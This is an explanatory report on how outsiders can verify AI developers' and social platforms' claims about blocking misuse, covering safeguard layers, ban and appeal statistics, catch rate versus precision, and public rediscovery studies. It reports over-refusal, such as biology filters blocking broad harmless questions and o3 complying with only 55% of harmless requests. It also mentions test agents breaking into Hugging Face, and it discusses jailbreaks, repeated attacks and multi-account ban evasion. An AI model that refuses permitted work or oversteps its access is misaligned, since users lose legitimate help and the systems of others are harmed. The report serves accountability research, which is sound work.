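# Independently verifying a developer's claims about how well it blocks misuse

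## What AI developers say about the misuse they block

Companies that develop large AI models write usage policies that limit what customers may do with the models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both forbid using their models to build weapons, break into other people's computers or sexually exploit children. Developers enforce these policies with safeguards, which are any measures that stop or limit misuse, such as the model's own refusals, filters on requests or answers, human review and account bans.

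Developers also publish statements about how well they block misuse. Governments, customers and investors rely on these statements, but few can check them because almost all of the evidence is on the developers' own servers.

### One forbidden request, step by step

Biosecurity specialists test AI models by asking, for example, how to disguise an order for dangerous DNA so that the laboratory making it does not recognise the sequence.

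The first obstacle to misuse is the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the model learns from a "constitution", a written set of principles, and how human trainers review its answers and reinforce the safer ones. A refusal is ordinary text in a conversation and need not be marked as enforcement, so a developer that wants to count refusals has to search the conversations it still stores.

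If the model does not refuse, filters called classifiers may still intervene. These are separate programs, often AI models themselves, that read the request, the answer or both and estimate whether the exchange breaks a rule. Anthropic runs several at once during a conversation, each looking for one type of harm. According to a summary by the AI security vendor NeuralTrust, OpenAI uses two stages for GPT-5.6, a family of models from July 2026. A fast classifier flags any conversation that touches on biology or hacking, and a second model, trained to reason about safety, then examines it. Another classifier monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If the pattern suggests harmful content, the text pauses until a separate check determines whether to block it or let it resume.

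At this point, the user may see the answer break off or a weaker model take over. In the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, down to an older model, Opus 4.8. Users can therefore often tell that something intervened, but not which rule it applied or how close the decision was. The developer's log can hold that information, but outsiders can't see it.

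The next step is review. One question about DNA screening may come from a student, but twenty variations on it from the same account probably do not, so a reviewer (an employee or another AI model) reads the flagged conversation in context and decides whether a violation took place. An outsider would learn more from that decision than from any other record in the sequence, because it is a judgement on whether the filter was right. It is also among the hardest records to obtain. Anyone who wants to repeat the judgement needs the conversation itself, so it matters how long conversations are kept. Mowshowitz notes that customers must let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days to use Fable at all.

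A confirmed violation can lead to a warning, a suspension or a permanent ban. A banned user may appeal, and someone at the company reviews the decision. The company tells the user the outcome of their case and later publishes a total across cases.

Developers disclose individual cases to outsiders in two situations. Police and other authorities can demand user data through legal process. And when a developer finds sexual images of children, it reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such material. Developers find many of these images by comparing a digital fingerprint of each upload, called a hash, with a database of known images. No comparable outside body routinely receives reports of requests like the DNA one.

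### Counts, test results and descriptions

Developers publish three kinds of information about this sequence: counts of actions taken, test results, and descriptions of the process that contain no numbers.

The best-known counts are Anthropic's ban totals, which the company publishes every half-year in its *Transparency Hub*, a web page on its safety practices. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. The August 2025 edition, Anthropic (2025), reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026), reported 1.45 million for the second half. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million, nearly eight times the previous total.

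| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Rules named as grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | Usage policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | Usage policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | Usage policy, terms of service, region rules |
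| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | Usage policy, terms of service, region rules |

The jump could reflect more misuse, stronger enforcement, better detection, more customers, or a few operators who opened accounts by the thousand. The fall in early 2025 is just as ambiguous. The grounds for a ban also seem to have widened. Until August 2025 the page named only the usage policy. Since January 2026 it has also listed the terms of service and the rules on which countries Anthropic serves, so the total may now include people banned for logging in from an unsupported country as well as people who asked for help with a weapon. Possibly only the wording changed and Anthropic had banned such accounts all along. A breakdown by reason would settle this, but the page doesn't have one.

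Bans rose about eightfold, but overturned bans rose about twenty-five-fold, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic may have banned people less carefully in 2026 or judged appeals more generously. Most banned users never appeal, so the number of wrongful bans could be far higher than 42,000, and it can't be calculated from these figures.

The child-safety counts on the same page do not measure the same thing in every edition. Anthropic reported 421, 613 and then 5,005 "pieces of content" to NCMEC in successive half-years, but for the first half of 2026 it switched units and gave 15,079 "reports". Its methods also changed, and it first mentioned classifiers alongside hash matching in the January 2026 edition. Classifiers do not account for most of the latest rise, however, because hash matching alone produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports. Classifiers found 2,018,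 and a residual category that includes grooming and trafficking holds 193. These add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports unexplained on the page.

Readers cannot calculate an enforcement rate from a count of 11.4 million bans without knowing how many violations took place. An enforcement rate is any published fraction that is supposed to show how well a company enforces its policy.

To test its safeguards, a developer, or someone it invites, assembles a set of forbidden requests, sends them to the model and reports the percentage that the safeguards stopped. Many of these results appear in a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and testing. Others appear in announcements. In July 2026 Anthropic said that a new classifier blocked one particular jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, "in over 99% of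 cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That percentage covers only attempts with that one technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks techniques that Anthropic had not yet seen.

A block rate also depends on which safeguards were switched on during the test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran its main misuse tests on the bare model, without the filters that protect the public product, and chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A product may therefore be well protected even if its model scores low on these tests, and a high score covers only one layer of the protection.

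The clearest example is GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, released on November 17, 2026. SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates the biological risks of AI, tested several versions before release, partly with requests to evade DNA screening like the one above. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with the full production safeguards refused 100% of these requests. With the biology filters disabled, the first version refused 2.1%, although comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but a user could still have applied the method to the dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100% even without the filters. The block rate for the complete product was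 the same before and after the fix. Before the fix, however, nearly all of the protection against these requests came from the filters, which a jailbreak might get past and which OpenAI can switch off for trusted customers.

A determined user keeps trying after a failed attempt, so OpenAI also tested Astra against automated attackers that adjust their strategy as they go. The model passes this test only if it withstands all *n* attacks. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that it stops 100 in a row is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure and some approaches never work, so 37% is only a rough indication. Still, the share of attempts blocked will usually be higher than the share of attackers blocked.

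The same system card reports some of the highest percentages now published, but for a slightly different measure. Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in, say, a web page, hoping the AI will obey them when it reads the page. The customer is a victim of this kind of attack, so the figure does not show how much misuse by customers is blocked.

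Some tests don't produce a percentage. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". How reassuring this is depends on how hard and how long people searched for one.

The third kind of statement describes the developer's process. For example, Anthropic's overview for the European Union, which covers May to December 2025, explains the training, the classifiers, the image matching and the action against accounts, but gives no rate for any of them. Anthropic reports numbers separately, in templates that EU rules prescribe. It says it filled these in "to the extent applicable and reasonably practicable" and that the format does not always suit a service like Claude.ai. An auditor could confirm that every component in such a description exists and is running without learning how much misuse gets through.

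Some descriptions of safeguards sound like measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's safeguards as its "most robust yet" and as enough to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The first phrase compares them with OpenAI's earlier safeguards, so it could be true even if they are weak. The second depends on what level of risk counts as low enough, and unless a level is stated, no outsider could show the claim to be false.

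### Why the claims now matter more

For years developers could defend releasing a model on the grounds that it lacked dangerous abilities. A model that knows too little virology to help anyone build a weapon, for example, needs no virology filter. Since 2025 that defence has been disappearing for the most advanced models. Developers now argue instead that even if a model has dangerous abilities, its safeguards keep them from people who would misuse them.

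In July 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a web browser and runs code, as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. This level is defined in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rulebook for dangerous abilities, and the company said it was activating the safeguards that go with it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it broadly. GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and OpenAI's card, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the company applied its "strongest safeguards yet". Outside evidence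 supports the claim that the abilities are real. On a test of practical virology knowledge, SecureBio measured about 61% for an early version of the model with its filters off, against an expert baseline of 21.6%.

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Selected organisations can apply for Mythos. Fable has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) this "allows us to make it available to all users". If the safeguards work much less well than Anthropic believes, the public has access to something close to Mythos.

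A developer can change a filter at any time, whereas a finished model's abilities are fairly stable. Fable 5 went through several such changes in its first two months. In the week of its release in June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, citing an alleged jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*, 2026). By July 1 it was back with the new classifier and the figure of over 99%. In early August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anyone who had verified a claim about the biology filter in July would have had to repeat the work after this change.

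Developers have good reasons to loosen a filter, since every false alarm turns away a legitimate user, but they also have commercial reasons. Before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic had to describe its business risks in a filing with the American securities regulator. In it, the company estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

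### Who can check, and what they can see

Verification means checking a claim that a developer has already made. It is narrower than evaluation, which measures what a model can do or how safe it is in general. SecureBio's virology score is an evaluation, and it would be informative even if OpenAI had made no claims about virology. To verify the figure of over 99% for Fable 5, a tester needs to know which technique Anthropic meant, what it counted as a case and which version of the classifier it ran, and then has to produce new attempts. Even if the claim is true, the model could be unsafe in other ways.

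Outsiders cannot check some claims because the developer holds the evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said that, based on retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Checking this would require the agents' records and a working copy of the safeguards as they stood in July, both of which OpenAI holds.

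Journalists mostly see what any customer sees. They can open an account, type in forbidden requests and talk to people who were banned. Occasionally an employee gives them an internal document, and they may then know more than a regulator. Academics start with the same access but have more time and better statistics. Some also get data under an agreement with the company, which then has a say in what they receive. Campaign groups often test on behalf of the people they want to protect, for instance by posing as teenagers. They are good at finding failures, but because they choose where to look, their findings seldom show how common failures are.

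A regulator can compel a company to disclose information, within the limits of the law it enforces. The EU overview exists because the Digital Services Act requires transparency reports, but it covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the act. The revenue estimate likewise became public through a securities filing, and the ban statistics don't include it.

Hired auditors and invited testers depend on the access the company gives them, which can be extensive. SecureBio chose its own methods and had versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with the filters removed. The production safeguards would have refused every request from a journalist with an ordinary account, who would have had no way to discover the 2.1%. But SecureBio tested its own set of requests on versions that OpenAI supplied before launch, and such a test cannot show how many of OpenAI's actual customers ask for the same thing and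 get it.

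## Which fraction an enforcement rate reports

To work out how many customers ask an AI model for something forbidden and get it, an outsider needs to know how many ask and what share of them the safeguards stop. Companies seldom publish that share, and most of the enforcement rates they do publish are other fractions that readers easily mistake for it. Social media companies have published such rates for longer than AI developers have, and leaked Facebook documents later provided an estimate of the share the company had not published.

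### Four fractions from one platform

Suppose that in one month a platform's users publish 1,000,000 posts that break its rules. The company removes 44,000 posts, of which 40,000 break the rules and 4,000 do not. The company's software found 38,000 of the 40,000 before any user reported them, and user reports led to the other 2,000. Posts on the platform get 10 billion views that month, including 5 million views of posts that break the rules.

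| Measure | Formula | On the invented platform |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | violations acted on ÷ all violations that occurred | 40,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 4% |
| Precision | actions that hit a real violation ÷ all actions | 40,000 ÷ 44,000 = 91% |
| Proactive rate | violations found before a user report ÷ violations acted on | 38,000 ÷ 40,000 = 95% |
| Prevalence | views of violating posts ÷ all views | 5 million ÷ 10 billion = 0.05% |

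Statisticians call the catch rate recall, and OpenAI uses that word in its system cards. The proactive rate in Meta's *Sharing results* (2024) has a slightly different denominator, which is everything the company acted on, including by mistake.

All four percentages are true of the same month, in which 960,000 of the 1,000,000 violating posts stayed up. The company can calculate the proactive rate from its log of removals. That rate would also be 95% if the company had removed only 40 violating posts and found 38 of them itself. The catch rate is much harder, because its denominator includes posts that nobody noticed. The company has to estimate their number, usually by having people label a random sample of posts.

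A company can even raise its proactive rate by enforcing less. If the invented company stopped reading user reports, the 2,000 posts that users reported would stay up. The catch rate would fall from 4% to 3.8%, and the proactive rate would rise from 95% to 100%.

### Facebook's public and internal figures

Facebook published a proactive rate for hate speech in its regular enforcement reports. The rate started at 23.6% and had passed 97% by October 2021, according to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) by Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity.

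People who repeated the figure often changed the fraction. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress in 2020 that the company removes 94% of the hate speech it finds, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power*. *Cross-checking Facebook*, an analysis by Rochefort and Rogoff for the advocacy project Ranking Digital Rights, describes a claim that Facebook proactively removes 95% of the posts its systems identify as hate speech. Both versions divide removals by detections, whereas the published rate divided the removals Facebook initiated itself by all removals. None of these fractions covers hate speech that Facebook never found, but listeners can easily miss the words "it finds" in a claim like Zuckerberg's.

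The internal estimates became public in the autumn of 2021 through Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data scientist who had copied company research. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of a Wall Street Journal report, quotes a mid-2019 note in which a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for just 2% of the views of forbidden hate speech. He doubted that Facebook could soon get beyond 10% to 20% without a major change in strategy. In March 2021 another team put the share at 3% to 5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. In CBS News' *Whistleblower*, an interview with Haugen, the reporter read from an internal study from that year that gave the same numbers but still called Facebook "the best in the world at it".

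Facebook's employees used different denominators in different estimates. The Journal describes shares of views, but one of the documents in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* refers to deleting "less than 5% of all of the hate speech posted to Facebook" and calls even this optimistic. The two measures can differ widely, because a filter that removes a post within seconds has caught one whole post but almost no views. Some of the estimates also covered only automated removals. According to ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* (2021), Facebook spokesman Andy Stone objected that they left out other measures, such as showing flagged posts lower in people's feeds. The 3% to 5% figure is therefore a rough catch rate for removals. Still, the true catch rate could be near 94% only if these ambiguities hid an almost twentyfold error.

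The public and internal figures can both be correct, just as 95% and 4% are both correct on the invented platform. Rochefort and Rogoff call the figures "not technically contradictory", but see them as typical of a company that obscures how it enforces its rules. In at least eight complaints to the American securities regulator, Haugen's lawyers argued that Facebook had misled investors.

The leaked documents also suggest that the proactive rate exaggerated improvements in the detection software, the one thing it was meant to track. In 2019, according to Fox Business, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes inflated the software's apparent success in the public statistics. Meta still publishes the rate. *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (The New Indian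 Express, October 2026) reported that Meta had acted on 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content worldwide in half a year and had detected more than 97% of them proactively.

### Testing the case for prevalence

Rosen answered that critics were looking at the wrong number. He agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and asked people to judge Facebook on prevalence, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters to about 0.05% of views. He explained that Facebook automatically removes a post only when it is confident that the post is hate speech, because a lower threshold would also remove posts that describe or condemn abuse. Instead, it shows doubtful posts to fewer people, which lowers prevalence but doesn't count toward a catch rate for removals.

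This is sound as an argument about exposure. If the invented company left all 960,000 posts up but moved them far enough down the feed to halve their views, users would see half as much hate speech, but the catch rate would still be 4%.

But prevalence also depends on how much hate speech people post and what else they view. A platform whose users rarely post hate speech could have a prevalence of 0.05% without removing a single post. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), Meta attributes a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to real-world events. That content rose by about a third, from 0.15–0.16% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to its use of large language models. Both explanations may be right, but nobody can confirm them from the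 percentages. Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, attributed the earlier fall in hate speech to both better technology and changes in the News Feed.

A small share of a very large total can also be a large number. Facebook first published the prevalence of hate speech in November 2020, putting it at 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, converted this into as many as 10 billion views a week, according to Abril (2020), *Facebook’s latest efforts to combat hate speech aren’t enough, ADL says*. The accuracy of that figure depends on an assumed total of nine or ten trillion views of all content each week.

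An average doesn't show how violating views are distributed among users. If the 5 million violating views on the invented platform were spread evenly over 10 million users, each would see one such post every two months, but if only 100,000 people saw them all, each would see 50 a month. The League therefore asked for separate figures for groups such as Muslims, Jews and Black people. Facebook told Abril that prevalence should not be used to make assumptions about the average user's experience. Haugen's documents also describe gaps by country and language, and a gap in one language may barely change a worldwide average. Employees wrote that, without classifiers for Hindi and Bengali, much anti-Muslim content was "never flagged or actioned", and that the action rate for hate speech in Afghanistan was "worryingly low".

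The company also decides what counts as a violation. In January 2025 Meta announced steps to allow more speech, and it began to rely more on user reports and less on its own searches, as described in The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Meta reported steady prevalence in most problem areas for the first half of 2026. But Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. These findings can both be true, because the group counted comments, while Meta estimates the share of views that go to content its current rules forbid. If a company decides to allow a kind of remark, views of it no longer count toward the numerator.

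Prevalence is an even worse measure of AI misuse than of hate speech. A hateful post does much of its harm through its audience, whereas an answer that helps someone build a weapon can do harm with only one reader. If one conversation in ten million contained such an answer, prevalence would be only 0.00001%, but a billion conversations would contain 100 of them. When a developer claims to block such requests, the catch rate is the better figure to ask for.

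### Attempts, accounts and people

A catch rate can count attempts, accounts or people, and the results may differ widely. OpenAI published a much-quoted catch rate of 98.7% in the April 2025 system card for its models o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). The rate is for a monitor that looks for biological and chemical risks and can block the model's answers. Testers spent about 1,000 hours trying to draw out dangerous material and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated the monitor on those conversations, and it missed 4.

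OpenAI calculated the figure from whole conversations, and only those that its testers had flagged, but it soon circulated as the share of "risky prompts" that the monitor blocked, for instance in CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. The estimate is also imprecise. Even if the 309 conversations had been a random sample of unsafe ones, which they were not, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 96.7% to 99.5%. OpenAI pointed out a bigger limitation, which is that the simulation did not cover attackers who try a new strategy after being blocked. OpenAI relies on additional human monitoring for those attackers.

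If each try had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries would be 1 − 0.987ⁿ, which is 12% for 10 tries and 48% for 50. Small differences in the catch rate change this chance a lot. Over 50 tries, it would be 22% at a catch rate of 99.5% and 81% at 96.7%.

Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and some requests are blocked however often they are repeated. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 1.3% of users know a technique that always works, nobody else ever succeeds, and everyone tries equally often. The safeguards still stop 98.7% of attempts, but a user is no more likely to succeed in 50 attempts than in one. The rate per attempt is the same as if attempts were independent, so it can't show how likely a determined user is to succeed, and the developer has to test that separately.

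Bans change the calculation by limiting the number of tries. Suppose again that tries are independent, and that each blocked try has a 10% chance of getting the account banned. An account then gets about nine tries on average before it succeeds or is banned. The chance that it succeeds before being banned is 0.013 ÷ (0.013 + 0.987 × 0.1), or about 12%. Without bans, a user who never gave up would eventually succeed. But a ban applies to an account, and a banned person may open another. Someone prepared to use up to five accounts has a 46% chance of at least one success. The same safeguards would then stop almost 99% of attempts, 88% of accounts and 54% of people with five accounts.

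In its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI lists people using several accounts and banned users returning among the weaknesses it prepares for. It also expects that anyone trying to cause severe biological harm would have to probe the model for weeks or months. If so, one forbidden answer is not enough to cause the harm, and a ban after that first answer can still prevent it. The share of people who get one forbidden answer would then overstate the share who get everything they need.

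### The price of a high catch rate

A filter that blocks every conversation has a catch rate of 100%, so a catch rate means little without a measure of how much harmless use the filter also blocks.

When violations are rare, even an accurate filter can block more harmless conversations than forbidden ones. Suppose that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 conversations contain a forbidden request, and that a filter blocks 99% of these and 1% of the rest. It blocks 990 forbidden conversations and 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of blocked conversations that contain a forbidden request, is about 9%.

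OpenAI gave both measures for the two stages of biology monitoring in ChatGPT agent. The fast classifier caught 96.0% of conversations about biology, with a precision of 73.7%. The second model caught 83.8% of dangerous conversations in its test, with a precision of 64.7%, so more than a third of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI wrote that it had deliberately accepted lower precision to catch more.

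OpenAI reported 98.7% for its monitoring in April 2025 and 83.8% in July. The drop doesn't show that the monitoring got worse, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases for the July test, including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Precision also depends on the choice of cases, since a test with more harmless conversations gives the filter more chances to flag one by mistake.

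The o3 card shows that a small gain in safety can come with a large drop in compliance with harmless requests. OpenAI tested how well its models refuse to pass forbidden requests to an image generator. When GPT-4o, an older model, made the refusals, the system avoided unsafe results 96% of the time and complied with 86% of harmless requests. With o3, it avoided unsafe results 98% of the time but complied with only 55% of harmless requests. In the card's text, OpenAI describes the models as performing "at parity", which is a fair description of how often they avoided unsafe results but badly misleading about their compliance with harmless requests.

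Meta estimates precision for its real enforcement, and first published it worldwide in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. At 91%, every million removals include about 90,000 mistakes. Precision had been lower in December 2024, when Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes a count of wrongful removals, which the company derives similarly from precision and the number of removals.

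The same mistakes look far rarer with a different denominator. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. It also said that its precision, the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so up to about one in eight removals on Instagram was wrong. The first percentage is much smaller because its denominator is all content, nearly all of which was never a candidate for removal.

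Meta's precision rose while it was choosing to enforce less. A company that acts only on the clearest cases will make fewer mistakes and miss more violations, so neither precision nor a catch rate is complete without the other. Precision is also easy to report backwards. On its page about precision, Meta gives the example that a score of 98% to 99% means 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 removals were "incorrectly identified as violating", when it should have written "correctly".

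### Why successful appeals are not an error rate

Anthropic doesn't publish the precision of its account bans, only the number of bans and appeals. In the second half of 2025, it upheld 1,700 appeals and lifted those bans. These were 3.3% of the 52,000 appeals filed and 0.12% of all bans, but neither percentage is an error rate.

Users filed only one appeal for every 28 bans, so the published counts are consistent with very different error rates. If 10% of the 1.45 million bans were wrong, the 1,700 successful appeals would mean that about one in 85 of the 145,000 wrongly banned users had appealed and won. If almost every wrongly banned user appealed and won, the true error rate would be close to 0.12%.

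People who appeal also differ from people who do not. Someone who did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal, which would make the share of appeals that succeed higher than the share of all bans that were wrong. A spammer with a thousand accounts might appeal for all of them or for none. Anthropic requires users to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, so someone locked out by a hacker can't appeal at all.

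The company also rules on appeals against its own decisions, so a wrongly rejected appeal looks like a correct ban in the statistics. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with almost a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and, a week after she appealed, told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta employees, without success until the New York Times intervened. These cases show that the appeals process can fail, but not how often. To estimate the error rate, reviewers would have to re-examine a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed.

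### What a claim must state

Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said in response to the Times that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. To check such a claim, an outsider needs to know what the company counted, when, out of what total, by which rule and on whose judgement. OpenAI's claim of 98.7% is clearer on most of these points.

| What the claim must state | OpenAI's 98.7%, April 2025 | Meta's 10% more violations, July 2026 |
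|---|---|---|
| Unit (attempt, conversation, post, account or person) | Conversation | Not given |
| Period | About 1,000 hours of testing, no dates | Not given |
| Denominator | 309 conversations flagged as unsafe | Not given |
| Definition of a violation | "Unsafe", with no rule attached to the figure | Not given |
| Who labelled the cases | The testers | Not given |

A checkable claim might read: "Across all our products, from July to December, our filters stopped 92% of conversations in which a user asked for help evading DNA screening, as defined in our published policy. Three outside biologists labelled the cases." An outsider would still need access to the conversations to check this, but would know exactly what to look for.

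The words "on all our products" matter because a filter can only catch misuse where it runs. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people produced 133 million exchanges there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The same setting turned off both blocking and logging, so anyone calculating a catch rate from the filter's logs would have unknowingly left out all of these exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

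The date of an enforcement rate matters because companies revise their rules and measurement methods. Meta acknowledges in *Getting better at measurement* that such revisions change the metrics, whether or not enforcement has improved. Rates from two periods are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition and method.

The choice of labeller can determine the result. For ChatGPT agent, biology experts labelled the difficult cases that OpenAI used to test its second model. The labels for the fast classifier were "synthetic", which usually means another AI model supplied them. If that model and the classifier both mistake a dangerous conversation for a harmless one, the test records no error.

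## Searching in public for what the company missed

Most posts on a social media platform are public, so anyone can look for forbidden ones and see whether they are still there. In public rediscovery, outsiders search for and find violations that the company's figures suggest it removed or blocked. This requires no permission or leaked documents. In 2018, two groups of researchers used it to test Facebook's and YouTube's public claims about terrorist propaganda.

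### Facebook profiles over five months

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook's AI tools took down content from ISIS and al-Qaeda, with 99% of it removed "before any person flags it to us". This is a proactive rate, the share of removed content that Facebook found before users reported it, and it doesn't measure how much of all such content Facebook caught. In a 2019 petition to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the National Whistleblower Center, a legal advocacy group in Washington, challenged the impression the figure gave.

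The researchers behind the petition searched Facebook in English and Arabic for the names of terrorist groups. They picked 12 users with public friend lists who named such a group as their employer or otherwise described themselves as terrorists. Those lists led to 3,228 profiles. Five months later, in December 2018, 884 of the profiles (27%) were gone. Of the 317 that had displayed a flag or other symbol of a terrorist group in a prominent photo, 122 (38%) were gone.

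The 27% figure is weak evidence because the researchers could not tell how many of the friends were terrorists, and having a terrorist as a Facebook friend is not in itself a violation. The 38% figure is stronger because anyone who opened those profiles could see the symbols. But the researchers counted profiles that were "removed or deactivated", and some users may have closed their own accounts, so Facebook may have removed fewer than 38% of the profiles.

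The petition's conclusion that "far more extremist content remains on the platform than is blocked" is too strong. Profiles that Facebook had deleted before the summer of 2018 could not appear on a friends list, so the sample included only profiles that had survived until then. The two percentages also measure different things. Facebook's 99% was about pieces of content from ISIS and al-Qaeda, whereas the researchers counted profiles, including some that supported the Taliban and other groups. An Associated Press report, which CBS News published as *Facebook auto-generates celebratory videos with extremist images*, mistakenly described the 38% as a share of posts.

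Facebook answered that it was detecting terrorist content "at a far higher success rate than even two years ago." It added, "We don't claim to find everything," which is a fair reading of its own statistic.

The petition's individual examples are more informative than its percentages. One user got past the block on the name of ISIS by swapping the words "Iraq" and "Syria". Facebook's software then generated a page for this misnamed employer, and the page stayed up from July to December. Other users put the group's name inside an image, where a text search would not find it, although Facebook told the Associated Press that its technology also scans text in images. The researchers also found five extremist designs among the decorative frames that users can put around their profile photos. Facebook had said that its staff approved every frame before anyone could use it, so these five prove that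 the review could fail and give Facebook specific cases to investigate.

### Known videos on YouTube

The Counter Extremism Project, a group that campaigns against extremist propaganda, avoided the question of who counts as a terrorist by searching only for videos it had already identified. For *The eGLYPH Web Crawler*, it compiled 229 ISIS videos and excerpts and computed a hash of each with its eGLYPH software, which can recognise a video even after someone has changed the resolution or speed. From March 8 to June 8, 2018, a program searched YouTube every 20 minutes for 183 keywords associated with ISIS and compared the results with the 229 hashes.

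It found 1,348 uploads from 278 accounts, with a total of 163,391 views. YouTube removed 76% of the uploads within two hours, a target that large technology companies had agreed with the G7 governments in 2017. The other 24% stayed up longer and collected 91% of the views.

| Time online | Uploads | Views | Average views per upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than two hours | 1,026 | 14,801 | 14 |
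| Two hours or longer | 322 | 148,590 | 461 |

Users repeatedly uploaded the same videos. One that called for attacks with guns and vehicles appeared on March 10 and stayed up for 29 hours. A different account posted it the next day, and that copy stayed up for 39 hours. Users then uploaded it at least ten more times before the study ended. The Project concluded that YouTube was probably not using its own hashes properly, since a working system should stop a known video at upload. YouTube may instead have compared hashes but required a closer match than eGLYPH did, so that copies with small edits got through.

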